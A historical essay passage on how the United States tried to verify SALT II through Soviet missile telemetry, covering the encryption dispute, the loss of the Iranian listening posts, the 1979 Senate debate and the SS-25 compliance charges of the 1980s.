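Soviet officials suspected, with good reason, that the United States was using verification as a cover for collecting military secrets. American stations had been recording Soviet telemetry since the 1950s, long before there was a treaty to verify, and the CIA would have wanted the recordings even without SALT. The signals revealed a missile's weight and how efficient and reliable its engines were.

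Some of Carter's aides also criticized Turner, accusing him of exaggerating the importance of telemetry for verification and so delaying the treaty, according to *U.S. Warns Russians to Stop Encoding Missile Data* (Burt, 1979). Turner was right that verifying the weight limits depended heavily on telemetry, but his agency also had an interest in keeping a source that was useful for much more than the treaty.

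The Soviet negotiators went further and claimed that telemetry was irrelevant to verification. They could defend that view under SALT I, which limited launchers, but doing so became much harder as the new treaty took shape. On 12 July 1978, according to the State Department, Vance told Soviet Foreign Minister Gromyko that limits on new missile types were one of the most important issues left. He also wanted to restrict changes to individual stages and to the bus. Analysts could not have checked most of these limits by counting silos.

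Soviet secrecy made a compromise harder. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, recalled at a 1994 conference that Soviet negotiators had never volunteered a figure for their own nuclear arms. They waited for the Americans to offer one and then accepted it or disagreed (Savranskaya and Welch 1994, *SALT II and the Growth of Mistrust*). Any list of protected data would therefore have had to come from the American side.

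### Two tests and three days in Geneva

On 29 July 1978, 17 days after Vance's presentation on new missile types, the Soviet Union tested an SS-18 and heavily encrypted its telemetry. The Americans could not read data that would have helped them estimate the missile's throw-weight and the characteristics of its reentry vehicles. Robinson's sources said that Soviet engineers used a one-time code, which made the signals practically impossible to decipher.

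The issue was public by December 1978. The Foreign Service Journal (2011) credits Malcolm Toon, the American ambassador in Moscow, with revealing it at the end of the year, although Beecher had published the main points on 5 December. Time's *Vance and Gromyko work on the last details of an arms pact* described encryption as perhaps the hardest remaining problem. Experts at the time thought the treaty had at most a 50 percent chance of Senate approval, so the administration could not ignore a warning from its intelligence chief.

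Vance and Gromyko met in Geneva from 21 to 23 December. On the first day, Vance understood Gromyko to say that they could agree on a principle banning any denial of telemetry that impeded verification. That day, the Soviet Union tested another SS-18 and again encrypted much of its telemetry.

Gromyko may not have known about the test. Dobrynin said that Soviet diplomats knew very little about what the General Staff was doing, though Gromyko, a member of the ruling Politburo, was better placed to know than an ambassador. Vance's reports on the next two days do not mention the test either.

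On 22 December, Vance reported in his *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State* (1978) that the Soviets had offered a revised text. Gromyko stressed that a condition in it, beginning with "provided", imposed an obligation on the Soviet Union. He added that the two sides could take disagreements about compliance to the Standing Consultative Commission. But he had not withdrawn the claim that telemetry was irrelevant, or acknowledged that denying it could impede verification.

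Vance tried to get that acknowledgment in private the next morning. His *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter* (1978) describes a sour three-hour meeting, mostly one-on-one and without interpreters. Vance told Gromyko that encryption like that of 29 July "would impede verification even under their language", and reported that Gromyko "did not contradict" him. Gromyko also accepted the modified text and promised to recommend it to the Politburo.

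The United States later relied on this silence, but it was weak evidence that Gromyko had agreed. He could have chosen not to argue, or thought he had conceded nothing. The State Department's historians found no other record of the conversation.

American officials had expected to finish the treaty that week. According to Time's *Carter's China deal may cause more trouble than he expected*, two members of the delegation had already flown home for Christmas, and the White House had told the television networks that Carter might make a major statement. Instead, Carter wrote on Vance's message, "They seem not to want an agreement at this time."

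### The note and the Vienna statement

In January 1979 the administration warned the Soviet Union that the test of 21 December had endangered the American ability to verify the treaty. Burt reported that the Americans named the test as an example of what the new clause would ban and said they would treat similar concealment as a violation. By the end of the month, the Soviets had not answered.

In the spring, Vance was still waiting for a Soviet reply on the last two issues, encryption and the definition of a new missile, according to Time's *Starting the campaign for a new U.S.-Soviet arms pact*. By then the United States had lost its listening posts in Iran. Vance gave Dobrynin a note stating that SALT should ban any encryption that impeded verification, "as indeed it did on July 29 and December 21". Dobrynin accepted the note, but the Soviet government would not directly acknowledge that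 such encryption would violate the treaty in the future. The Americans had therefore put their interpretation on record without getting Soviet consent.

The Americans got a little more in Vienna in June 1979, where Carter and Brezhnev signed the treaty. According to the American account, the Soviets said there must be no encryption of information "involving parameters covered by the Treaty" and that the two sides had an understanding on this. The Soviets had now conceded that some telemetry mattered to verification, but the wording left a large gap, because the treaty covered throw-weight but not acceleration or fuel flow. The Americans took the statement to protect every channel they needed to calculate throw-weight, but a Soviet engineer could have read it more literally and encrypted the acceleration data.

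### "Deliberate", "denial" and "impedes"

Article XV(3) of SALT II repeated the SALT I ban on "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification by national technical means". The Second Common Understanding on telemetry, in the signed notes to the treaty, left each side "free to use various methods of transmitting telemetric information during testing, including its encryption". But it prohibited "deliberate denial of telemetric information, such as through the use of telemetry encryption", if the denial impeded verification of compliance with the treaty.

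Nobody encrypts a signal by accident, so the dispute over the word "deliberate" was about purpose. Another note defined concealment measures as those carried out "deliberately to hinder or deliberately to impede verification". If Soviet engineers encrypted a whole signal to protect their guidance secrets and incidentally hid the throw-weight, they could say that they had not meant to hinder verification. The telemetry clause seems stricter, because it requires only that the denial be deliberate and have the forbidden effect. But it also refers back to Article XV(3), so a Soviet lawyer could argue that the test of purpose still applied.

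Carter's advisers had used the term "denial" in 1977 for encryption, capsules and similar methods, and the words "such as" in the clause suggest that encryption was only one example of denial. Robinson, writing two months before the signing, reported that the draft did not specifically rule out capsules. A capsule that denied the Americans data on throw-weight would seem to fall under the final wording. But the clause protected "telemetric information", and a tester could argue that measurements he had never transmitted by radio were not telemetry.

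**Impedes** means less than "prevents", so encryption could impede verification without denying analysts a measurement completely. But the negotiators did not specify how much worse an estimate had to become. If losing a channel widened the margin of error on throw-weight from 5 to 10 percent, the two sides could disagree about whether that impeded verification.

The effect also depended on the observer's equipment and methods, which the observer kept secret, so Soviet engineers could not know for certain which channels the Americans needed. Their obligations could change even if they did nothing different. If the United States lost a listening station and had fewer recordings, the same encryption could impede verification more than it had the year before.

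### Rowny's "Catch 22"

Rowny thought the Americans had given in to a "Catch 22" in December 1978. By his account, the Soviets promised not to encrypt information covered by the treaty's provisions, then refused to include the provisions the Americans wanted, which made the promise "meaningless". He sent his objections to the Joint Chiefs, but the White House overruled the Chiefs on most of the concessions they opposed. By the end of the year he had decided he could not support the treaty.

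He overstated the point. The treaty did limit launch-weight, throw-weight, and the number and weight of reentry vehicles, so the promise covered the data that analysts needed to check those limits. His objection was much stronger on accuracy. In July 1977, Carter's advisers had wanted a missile to count as a new type if its guidance system changed. The final definition left guidance out, and Soviet negotiators cited data on accuracy as an example of what they should be free to encrypt. Better guidance was one of the main changes in the improved missiles that had alarmed American planners since the tests of October 1977.

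An official told Robinson that losing the accuracy data was not a major concern, because the United States had a secret way to measure accuracy without telemetry. The official was probably too confident, since Soviet test records later showed that the agencies had overestimated the accuracy of the improved missiles.

Supporters of the clause replied that the Standing Consultative Commission could settle any dispute. Warnke and Earle both relied on it, and if Robinson was right, an American complaint to the commission had already persuaded the Soviets to stop encrypting once. But the commission had not resolved the complaint about shelters over American silos by 1976, and the negotiators finally wrote into SALT II a rule against shelters that impeded verification.

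The two sides could also only discuss disputes in the commission, which had no power to decide who was right. A Senate staff report on the treaty noted that they had no agreed criteria for when a denial of telemetry could impede verification, and American negotiators conceded that this was a "judgment call". To argue their case in the commission, the Americans might have to tell Soviet officials which channels they needed, and they had accepted a general rule partly to avoid revealing this.

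## 1979: The loss of the Iranian listening posts and the Senate debate

SALT II banned encryption only for telemetry that the United States needed to check compliance with the treaty. When Carter and Brezhnev signed it in June 1979, the United States had lost its two best ground stations for recording that telemetry, both in northern Iran. The CIA had abandoned them during the revolution earlier that year. Senators then had to decide whether the United States could still detect Soviet cheating.

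### Two stations in northern Iran

In 1956 the CIA concluded that it could intercept Soviet communications, and perhaps telemetry, from northern Iran. According to Bernard, it set up a secret temporary post called EGGSHELL at a hunting palace of the Shah, Iran's ruler, near the Caspian town of Behshahr. The post's first target was Kapustin Yar, but in 1959 it began recording telemetry from Tyuratam. The CIA eventually made it permanent as TACKSMAN I. "Tacksman" is a Scottish word for a tenant of a clan chief, and The Space Review's *Lazy Cat on a mountaintop* interprets the name as a joke about the rent the agency paid the Shah.

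TACKSMAN II followed in 1964, on a mountain near Kabkan in the northeast. After the Peshawar station in Pakistan closed, the Iranian stations took over much of its work.

Philip McCabe, who worked at both stations in the early 1970s, described Kabkan in a New York Times interview reprinted in the Federation of American Scientists' *A Sourcebook on the TACKSMAN I and TACKSMAN II ELINT Bases* (2024). About 15 to 18 Americans ran the equipment at 6,500 feet (2 km) and rested at a base in the valley with a pool and a tennis court. A plane collected their tapes twice a week. After an important test, one of the Americans carried the data to the United States within 29 hours. Soviet aircraft sometimes flew a few hundred feet above the station to photograph the antennas. McCabe said that Soviet analysts could tell from the antennas' size and shape which frequencies the Americans were monitoring,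 and then tried to deceive them.

Besides recording telemetry, the stations had radar. From the Caspian site, a CIA project called Melody picked up Soviet radar beams that bounced off missiles in flight, which revealed radars far beyond the horizon. Late in the Shah's rule the agency installed a telescope at Kabkan to detect lasers aimed at American satellites, but it never went into use.

### What the first stage revealed

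Kabkan is about 1,030 km from Tyuratam. At sea level, a station that far away can receive a missile's signal only from a height of about 83 km. But a mountaintop adds the distance to its own horizon, just as an aircraft's altitude does. From 2 km up the horizon is 159 km away, so the missile had to climb only to

*h = (1,030 − 159)² / 2R ≈ 60 km*

The air bends radio waves slightly, which by engineers' usual allowance lowers the minimum altitude for receiving a missile's signals to about 40 km. That was low enough to catch the end of the first stage's burn on some flights.

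The seconds before a missile drops its first stage mattered because its acceleration afterward depends only on the weight and thrust of what is left. Two missiles with the same upper stage but different first stages would produce the same telemetry after separation. Later signals could help analysts estimate throw-weight, but not launch-weight.

The hypothetical second stage in the earlier example weighed 28 tonnes when loaded. Suppose that its first stage burned for 100 seconds, and that Kabkan recorded the last ten, in which acceleration rose by 22 percent. The missile was therefore losing 22 percent of its burnout weight every ten seconds, and at that rate the remaining weight would have lasted another 45 seconds. So the burnout weight was about 0.45 times *P*, the weight of the propellant burned. If the empty first stage weighed a tenth of its propellant,

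*28 + 0.1P = 0.45P*

which gives 80 tonnes of propellant and a launch-weight of 80 + 8 + 28, or 116 tonnes.

Estimates from such a short recording were sensitive to misreading. An analyst who read the rise as 20 percent would get a launch weight of 105 tonnes, nearly 10 percent too low. That error was about twice the 5 percent change that SALT II allowed. With 30 seconds of recording, the same misreading would change the estimate by only about 3 percent. Photographs could show whether a missile had grown, but not whether Soviet engineers had filled the same tanks with denser propellants.

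### The evacuation

The Americans at Behshahr departed on 31 January 1979 in such a hurry that they left their clothes in their houses. At Kabkan, revolutionaries held the technicians captive, but all 22 were out of Iran by early March.

Two American correspondents visited Behshahr in May. The air-conditioning still cooled the white radar dome, machinery hummed behind locked doors, and about 50 Iranian airmen guarded the site. The 23-year-old lieutenant in charge said he was keeping everything in working order until the Americans told him what to do with it. Six unused barrels for destroying documents stood beside the dome. A source told the reporters that someone had already dealt with the secret coding equipment and that a spy would learn little from the rest.

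### One year or five

In April, Admiral Turner, the director of central intelligence, told senators that the United States would need up to five years to replace everything the lost stations had provided, and his estimate leaked. Senator Jake Garn, a Utah Republican, said that nothing could make up for the stations before 1984 and that verifying the treaty was impossible.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown answered on 17 April. In a statement printed with The New York Times' *Brown Sees Pact to Curtail Arms Verifiable by '80* (1979), he said that recovering the full capability would take until 1983 or 1984, but that recovering enough to verify SALT II adequately would take "about a year". The Press' *Doubt over S.A.L.T* (1979) noted that the longer estimate confirmed the leaked CIA figure. Brown's shorter estimate did not conflict with Turner's because it covered only the capability needed for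 verification.

Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman of Ohio State University explained the reasoning in *SALT II*, a paper for a mock Senate hearing that June. Military planners want to know everything about a rival's missile, including how reliable it is and how efficiently its engines burn, but a treaty inspector needs to know only the properties that the treaty limits, and only precisely enough to detect a significant breach.

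That argument is sound for most of the treaty but weaker for the 5 percent rule, which required about as much precision as a military planner could want. Brown himself said that much of the information from Iran was "connected with features that will be limited" by SALT II, so the two tasks overlapped most in the data the Americans had just lost.

Brown also argued that a new or modified ICBM needed about 20 test flights over several years, so analysts could miss some flights and still judge the series as a whole. If the remaining stations obtained useful early data on only one flight in five, the chance of getting none from 20 flights would be about 1 percent. But the calculation assumes that the Americans would miss flights at random. Soviet engineers could encrypt the data on every flight, and a long series does not correct an error that affects every measurement.

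### Looking for a replacement

The administration first hoped to fly U-2s along Turkey's border with the Soviet Union. Cord Meyer, a former CIA official who doubted Soviet good faith, wrote in his column *The Verification Gap* (1979) that Turkey would agree only if the Soviets did, and that Carter failed to persuade Brezhnev in Vienna. Meyer is also the main source for what came next. The administration then proposed the EB-57, a two-seat jet without the U-2's history of espionage, hoping the Soviets would not recognize its purpose. The American ambassador, Ronald Spiers, objected that the Turks would have to refuse because the risk of exposure was too high. Washington overruled him, and Prime Minister Bülent Ecevit declined in mid-August.

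The table uses the same formulas for Kabkan and the alternatives. The formulas leave out mountains, the bending of radio waves and the missile's movement during its climb.

| Position | Distance to Tyuratam | Lowest height at which it could receive the missile's signal |
|---|---|---|
| Kabkan | 1,030 km | 60 km |
| U-2 over the eastern Turkish border | 1,670 km | 105 km |
| EB-57 over the same border | 1,670 km | 120 km |
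| Behshahr | 1,310 km | 135 km |
| Korla, western China | 1,880 km | 280 km |
| Trabzon, Turkey | 1,980 km | 310 km |
| Vadsø, northern Norway | 3,250 km | 830 km |

Lieutenant General Daniel Graham, a former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, called it "fraudulent" to claim that Turkish stations could do the work of the Iranian ones. In Newsweek's *The Key SALT Issue* (1979), he said the Caucasus Mountains would block the early signals. He was right about the ground stations, though the curve of the Earth would have blocked those signals even without the mountains. The aircraft would have picked up signals from much of the second stage's burn, but probably little or nothing from the first.

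Norway's stations in the far north, about 900 km from Plesetsk, could help monitor the solid-fuel ICBMs that the Soviet Union tested there. They were far too distant to pick up a launch from Tyuratam, where it tested the large liquid-fuel ones. Ships and the radar on Shemya could observe only the end of a flight.

In April 1979 China's leader, Deng Xiaoping, told visiting American senators that he might accept American monitoring equipment in China if Chinese crews operated it. Stations at Korla and Qitai, in the Xinjiang region, were working by the early 1980s. They could follow missiles on their way to Kamchatka, but they were too far from Tyuratam to record a missile's first stage.

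Satellites were the remaining option. The Rhyolites could pick up a missile on its pad, but Turner told the Senate that a satellite able to collect the missing telemetry could not be in orbit before 1984, according to Meyer. Distance is one likely reason. A signal is well over a thousand times weaker in high orbit than at Kabkan, so a satellite needs a far larger antenna to record the same channel as clearly. In *The Battle Over Verification* (1979), Paul Bennett and Kupperman argued opposite sides of the question, and Bennett, an arms control specialist with the Union of Concerned Scientists, suggested launching small research rockets to shadow Soviet tests as a stopgap. Officials also considered another high-altitude jet, the WB-57F, according to The Space Review.

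In late April the administration tried to calm the Senate by releasing secret data. The United States had just tracked an SS-18 from Tyuratam to Kamchatka without the Iranian posts, according to The Press' *U.S. bid to ease S.A.L.T. fears* (1979). This showed that the Soviet Union could not hide a test, but not whether analysts could still estimate the missile's weight.

### The satellite manual

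The Americans had also lost secrets about their satellites. William Kampiles, a former CIA clerk, had sold the Soviet Union the technical manual for the KH-11, the newest photographic satellite, for $3,000. Christopher Boyce, who worked for the company that built the Rhyolites, had passed information about them to the Soviets through a friend, Andrew Daulton Lee.

Charles Kupperman of the Committee on the Present Danger, the anti-SALT group to which Nitze belonged, wrote that the Soviets now knew what American satellites could see on each pass. That would help them hide anything they could move indoors, but it was much less useful for hiding silos, which take so long to build that satellites photograph the site many times. The Boyce case probably did more harm to the weight limits, because Soviet engineers learned from it that encrypting their telemetry would deny it to satellites as well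 as to ground stations.

### What counted as "adequate"

The standard was "adequate" verification, and nobody in the administration claimed that the United States could detect every violation. Milburn and Watman defined adequate verification as a chance of timely discovery high enough to deter a significant violation. They argued that a small breach of any single limit would matter little if it could not change the strategic balance.

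To show how hard it would be to cheat, they divided a new weapons program after the research stage into development, testing, production and deployment. If the United States had only an even chance of noticing each of these four stages, all four would escape notice about 6 percent of the time. The calculation assumes that the four chances are independent, though a country that hides one stage well may hide the others well too. It also fits a secret new weapon much better than the harder case in the treaty, a known missile that Soviet engineers had made 8 percent heavier. American analysts would certainly see that missile fly, but they would have to measure it to detect the change.

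Brown made a similar argument to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in July. He called it "inconceivable" that the Soviets could develop and deploy a new ICBM without detection, according to Time's *Spies in the Sky* (1979). John Glenn, an Ohio Democrat and former astronaut whom many senators trusted on the subject, replied that Brown played down telemetry while intelligence analysts called it the key.

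Glenn had been a problem for the White House since April, when he planned to say at a submarine christening that he had serious doubts about verification. Carter spent half an hour on the telephone persuading him to cut part of the speech. By July Glenn was considering three conditions for his vote. The Senate would urge the Soviet Union not to encrypt any telemetry, the administration would tell Congress whenever it complained to the Standing Consultative Commission, and the Soviet Union would announce all its ICBM tests in advance. Advance notice would have helped most, because it would have given aircraft and ships time to get into position. It was also the only condition that required Soviet consent, and State Department officials expected the Soviets to refuse.

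Secrecy made the argument harder to settle. White House aides complained that they had answers to the critics but could not give some of them even in a closed session of the Senate. Malcolm Toon, the ambassador in Moscow, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, in hearings published as *The SALT II Treaty* (1979), that he had thought the treaty a good one but had withheld judgment on whether it could be verified, partly because of the loss of the Iranian posts. Secret briefings in Washington satisfied him that no militarily significant violation could escape detection, but the public could not check what he had been told.

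Turner gave his own assessment on 1 August in a letter to the committee's chairman, Frank Church (CIA, *Dear Mr. Chairman*, 1979). He wrote that his agencies could monitor most provisions well enough to be confident that the Soviets could not gain "a substantial strategic advantage through cheating". For the few others, he expected Soviet leaders to decide that the gains were not worth the risks, a judgment about Soviet motives that could not have come from a listening station.

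In October the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States* (1979) rated how well the treaty's provisions could be monitored. The United States could monitor most of the numerical limits with high or high-moderate confidence, most of the limits on the properties of weapons with high to moderate confidence, and some provisions only with low confidence. The ratings assumed that the Soviet Union would keep to its current practices, and the committee warned that changes in those practices, including some the treaty allowed, could reduce that confidence. It expected the Soviets to exploit every ambiguity. It recommended giving outside experts roughly what the Soviets knew about American sensors and having them devise ways to cheat, so that analysts could look for the signs.

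Even so, the committee found that the treaty "enhances the ability of the United States to monitor" the forces it limited. Without it, the Soviet Union could hide whatever it chose. This was the strongest argument for the treaty, because the Iranian stations were gone whether or not the Senate approved it. But it did not address the objection that the limits themselves were bad. Kupperman wrote that a bad agreement would remain bad even if it were "wholly verifiable".

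### Cuba and Afghanistan

At the end of August, Church announced that American intelligence had found a Soviet combat brigade in Cuba, and he postponed the hearings on the treaty. Officials later concluded that Soviet troops had been there since the early 1960s. Meyer wrote that the long delay in spotting the troops had raised new doubts in the Senate about verification, and that the discovery strengthened the argument that the Soviets could not be trusted with a treaty that was less than fully verifiable. The brigade was a poor test of the ability to monitor missiles, because troops can stay in barracks for years but an ICBM has to be flight-tested. Still, the doubts were easy to grasp without understanding telemetry, and the affair delayed the treaty by about two months.

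On 9 November the Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty by nine votes to six, with Glenn one of two Democrats voting against it. The administration needed two thirds of the Senate and would have struggled to get there without him. The dispute over verification therefore probably lost the treaty some votes and certainly delayed it, since the White House had spent the spring and summer defending its ability to monitor Soviet tests.

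By then the Senate had other reasons to hesitate over the treaty. Iranian students had seized the American embassy in Tehran five days before the committee voted, and many senators wanted higher military spending before they would accept any arms treaty. In late December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. On 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to put off its debate, and it never voted on the treaty. A working station at Kabkan might have won Glenn's vote in November, but it could hardly have saved the treaty after the invasion.

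## 1981 to 1986: Soviet encryption and the SS-25 dispute

The Senate never voted on SALT II, but both governments said they would respect its limits. In 1982 Reagan, who thought the treaty fundamentally flawed, promised not to undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. By then Soviet missile tests had become harder to monitor. The Washington Post reported that the Soviets had sharply increased their encryption of test data around 1981. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they encrypted data from the SS-N-20, a submarine-launched missile, and two new ICBMs, the SS-24 and SS-25. American officials also worried that Soviet engineers were storing data in capsules or sending it in narrow beams.

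The exact level of encryption was secret, but published figures ranged from 30 to 98 percent. On a missile with 50 channels, that would mean hiding between 15 and 49 of them. Compliance with the treaty depended on which channels the Soviets hid rather than how many, so the 30 percent figure proves little. Encrypting 98 percent would be much harder to defend, because analysts could not have worked out throw-weight from a single channel.

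### Why the Soviets encrypted more

Ralph Earle, the last chief SALT II negotiator, thought the Soviets had increased their encryption once the United States made clear that it would not ratify the treaty, though he called this a "subjective view". He had defended the encryption clause, so he had reason to prefer an explanation in which the clause had worked until Washington abandoned the treaty. The timing roughly fits, since Carter asked the Senate in January 1980 to put off its debate on the treaty and Reagan took office a year later.

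The Federation of American Scientists suggested that the Soviets might be hiding their missiles' accuracy because the United States was looking for ways to make its own ICBMs harder to destroy. The treaty allowed them to hide it. But wanting to hide accuracy doesn't explain why they would encrypt data on weight, unless their engineers found it simpler to encrypt nearly everything or did not want to show which channels mattered.

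The Reagan administration suspected that the Soviets were encrypting telemetry to conceal violations of SALT II. That cannot fully explain the increase in encryption, which began more than a year before the SS-24 first flew in October 1982 and the SS-25 in February 1983. But officials told the Post that encryption was heaviest on the SS-25, the missile whose legality was most doubtful.

### A new missile or an old one

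The Soviet Union told the United States that the SS-24, which carried ten warheads, was the one new type of ICBM that SALT II allowed it. On 8 February 1983 it tested the SS-25 from Plesetsk without a formal explanation. When the Americans asked, it said the missile was a modernized SS-13.

The SS-13 dated from 1965, and its guidance and motors had given so much trouble that the Soviet Union deployed only 60. A modernized missile had to keep the same number of stages and type of propellant as the old one, and the SS-25, like the SS-13, had three solid-fuel stages. A modernized missile also had to stay within 5 percent of the old one in length, diameter, launch-weight and throw-weight. The negotiators had settled on 5 percent partly because they doubted that either side could detect a smaller change from outside.

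The United States could have avoided the dispute by listing the missiles that each side could modernize. It had obtained a ban on one missile, the SS-16, by name. Some analysts noticed another possible loophole. The treaty fixed a new missile's measurements only at its 25th test flight, or at the last flight before deployment if that came sooner, so the Soviets might have called the SS-25 a variation of the SS-24, but they never did.

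### Comparing two uncertain weights

The Americans had incomplete data on both the SS-13 and the SS-25. In the 1960s they had not obtained full measurements of the SS-13's launch-weight and throw-weight. Both missiles used solid fuel, so analysts could not work out their size from the sloshing or falling levels of liquid fuel. Soviet encryption limited the data on the SS-25, and American ships in the Bering Sea were reportedly out of action during at least one test. In March 1983, after a review by several agencies, Reagan said it was difficult to have "hard and fast evidence" of a violation.

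*Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, a paper critical of the SALT agreements, asked how anyone could verify a 5 percent change from "a baseline which we only know to within ten percent". With that uncertainty, a missile that seemed 5 percent heavier than its predecessor might be anywhere from about 5 percent lighter to 17 percent heavier, even if analysts had measured the new missile perfectly.

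But the American figure for the SS-25 was far above the limit. By 1986 the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency put its throw-weight 50 percent above the SS-13's. Marshal Akhromeev, by then chief of the General Staff, replied that the Americans had underestimated the SS-13 and overestimated the SS-25. Suppose that he was right and that both estimates were wrong by the same fraction *e*. The true ratio of the two throw-weights would then be

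*1.5 × (1 − e) / (1 + e)*

| Error in each estimate, in opposite directions | True increase in throw-weight |
|---|---|
| None | 50 percent |
| 5 percent | 36 percent |
| 10 percent | 23 percent |
| 15 percent | 11 percent |
| 18 percent | 4 percent |

Both errors would therefore have to reach almost 18 percent before the SS-25 met the rule. If only the SS-13 estimate were wrong, that missile's true throw-weight would have to be 43 percent higher than the Americans thought. American analysts had disagreed by more than that about the SS-8 in the early 1960s. But the Soviet government refused to publish the throw-weights of the two missiles, which could have supported its claim. The American charge was probably right, although nobody outside the Soviet Union could prove it.

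### The warhead that seemed too light

The administration made a second charge that would apply even if Moscow was right that the SS-25 was an old type. SALT II barred either side from testing or deploying an existing type of single-warhead ICBM with a bus if the reentry vehicle weighed less than half the missile's throw-weight. On most missiles, the warheads and their reentry vehicles made up about half the throw-weight, and the bus, its fuel and the guidance system most of the rest. If a single warhead weighed much less than half, the missile might be able to carry more, and the country that built it could add them quickly after leaving the treaty.

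American intelligence reportedly estimated that the SS-25's reentry vehicle made up 40 to 50 percent of the missile's throw-weight. The Soviets replied that the real reentry vehicle made up more than half, and implied that they had flown the tests with a lighter instrument package in its place. If so, the American measurement could have been correct for the test flights but wrong for the weapon itself.

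The excuse was awkward for the Soviets because the treaty banned testing, as well as deploying, a missile with too light a reentry vehicle. The excuse worked only if the instrument package did not itself count as a reentry vehicle. With four or five flights to study by early 1984, the Americans could not rule this out. They also had to consider that the SS-13 had no bus. Missiles without a bus fell under a looser rule, which the SS-25 clearly met, but the Soviets chose not to rely on that rule.

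On the reported figures, the charge had little military significance. If one reentry vehicle took up 45 percent of the throw-weight, a second of the same size would leave only 10 percent for the bus, its fuel and the guidance. But Denis Clift, a Defense Intelligence Agency official, said in June 1985 that one version of the SS-25 seemed able to carry several smaller warheads, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Gains and Gaps in Strategic Forces* (1985).

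### Which channels?

Everard, in *Arms Control Discourse*, found that the Reagan administration gave the Standing Consultative Commission a much smaller role between 1981 and 1985 than Carter had. The administration hesitated for months before raising encryption there in 1983, reportedly because it feared legitimizing a treaty it did not want to ratify.

The Soviets replied that their encryption did not impede verification. Unnamed officials quoted by the Federation of American Scientists said the Soviets also offered to discuss the subject if the United States would say which channels it needed. Washington answered that the Soviets already knew and that it had no need to discuss it further.

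The American answer weakened the case for secrecy. Naming the channels would have revealed little if Soviet engineers already knew which ones mattered, and if they did not know, the United States could not easily accuse them of hiding those channels deliberately. The Federation argued that Washington should name the channels, because identifying data the Soviets had already encrypted could do no further harm to American intelligence.

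That was mostly right, but a complete list would also have included channels that the Soviets still sent unencrypted, so it would have carried the same risk that had counted against a list during the negotiations. It would have implied, too, that the Soviets could encrypt everything else. A list of quantities, like the one Vance may have proposed in 1978, would have reduced the first risk.

The Soviet offer also committed Moscow only to a discussion. Moscow could have stopped encrypting acceleration data, whose importance was obvious, without waiting for a list.

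The agencies later found a request they could make without identifying a channel. The National Reconnaissance Office's *Telemetry Signal Parameters* (1990) recommended that, under a future treaty, the Soviets at least keep their existing transmission power and signal characteristics, so that American satellites could still pick up the data.

### The compliance reports

In January 1984, after Senate conservatives demanded it, Reagan sent Congress a report with seven charges of Soviet violations. The report listed the SS-25 as a probable violation of the limit on new types, and the encryption and the light reentry vehicle as outright violations. Other charges concerned the Abalakova radar, which American officials usually called the Krasnoyarsk radar, and the size of Soviet underground nuclear tests.

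A year later, the White House's secret directive *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements* (February 1985) reviewed 19 issues and dropped the word "probable" from the finding on the SS-25, citing "convincing evidence" from two years of tests. But more SS-25 flights could improve only the estimate of that missile. The directive did not say whether analysts had also improved their estimate of the SS-13, with which the SS-25 was being compared.

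Its finding on encryption shows how uncertain the treaty's legal status had become. It said that the Soviets had violated a legal obligation before 1981, while SALT II was awaiting ratification, and a political commitment since 1982. The wording left out 1981, about when the Soviets sharply increased their encryption.

The Soviet government rejected the charges. In June 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords*, it said that Reagan knew there was no second new Soviet missile and was using the SS-25 to justify the MX and the Midgetman, a small American ICBM then in development. The Midgetman would have been a second new American type, after the MX, but American officials told the Post that it was not yet a violation because it was still far from its first test flight.

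Critics in the United States accepted that the Soviets were exploiting the treaty's loopholes but thought the military effect was small. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that the Scowcroft Commission had itself favored mobile missiles with one warhead, because they were harder to destroy and threatened fewer targets. The federation also warned that the Soviet Union had more missile production lines running than the United States and would gain more if the treaty collapsed.

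Deployment figures supported the critics on the SS-25. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger said in June 1986 that the Soviet Union had deployed 72 of the missiles. They carried less than 1 percent of the more than 9,000 warheads on Soviet ballistic missiles. Encryption was the more serious problem because it also made every later missile harder to assess.

The administration conceded part of the argument in private. In December 1985 a second directive, the White House's *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements* (1985), said that some violations were "of little apparent military significance in their own right" but could become precedents for more dangerous ones. The concern about precedents was reasonable, although it could also apply to the Midgetman.

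### The end of the limits

SALT II would have expired on 31 December 1985 even if the Senate had approved it. In June 1985 Reagan decided to keep within its limits a little longer, and the United States dismantled a missile submarine to make room for a new one. On 27 May 1986, Reagan's *Statement on Soviet and United States Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (1986) announced that the United States would no longer base its forces on the SALT limits. It cited the SS-25, the encryption and the radar, and objected that the treaty allowed both sides to build up their forces.

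The United States would stay within the limits for a few more months because it was retiring two old submarines anyway. It would then exceed the ceiling of 1,320 on MIRVed missiles and bombers carrying cruise missiles when it equipped its 131st B-52 with cruise missiles. Reagan said he hoped the Soviets would use the time to take "constructive steps".

In April, Gregg and Watson sent George Bush, by then vice president, a memorandum titled *President's Tentative Decision on Interim Restraint*. They called the SS-25 violation irreversible and thought it would be very difficult, if not impossible, for the Soviets to return to compliance. They also gave a practical reason for the timing, which was that by November the United States would have no old submarines left to trade for the extra bomber and could stay within the limits only by scrapping weapons that still worked.

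The secret version of the decision, the White House's *National Security Decision Directive 227*, ordered the Defense Department to preserve options for encrypting American telemetry and to recommend a policy by the end of June. Reagan did not announce this order, which exempted the Trident D-5, a new submarine missile. John Poindexter, his national security adviser, had told him in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Poindexter)* that the encryption issue "should be kept out of the public record". Publishing the order would have weakened the American complaint, since the administration was considering the practice it condemned.

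The Standing Consultative Commission held a special session in July at Soviet request. The Americans promised not to deploy more missile launchers and bombers, or more ballistic missile warheads, than the Soviet Union, and again proposed mutual restraint, but the Soviets refused. On 28 November 1986 the United States exceeded the limit by deploying the 131st bomber.

Reagan's 1987 *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on Soviet Noncompliance* repeated that Soviet encryption had impeded American verification of SALT II. But the report's detailed findings left out both the encryption and the SS-25 because the United States no longer observed the treaty.

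## 1985 to 2008: The estimates checked against joint tests and Soviet records

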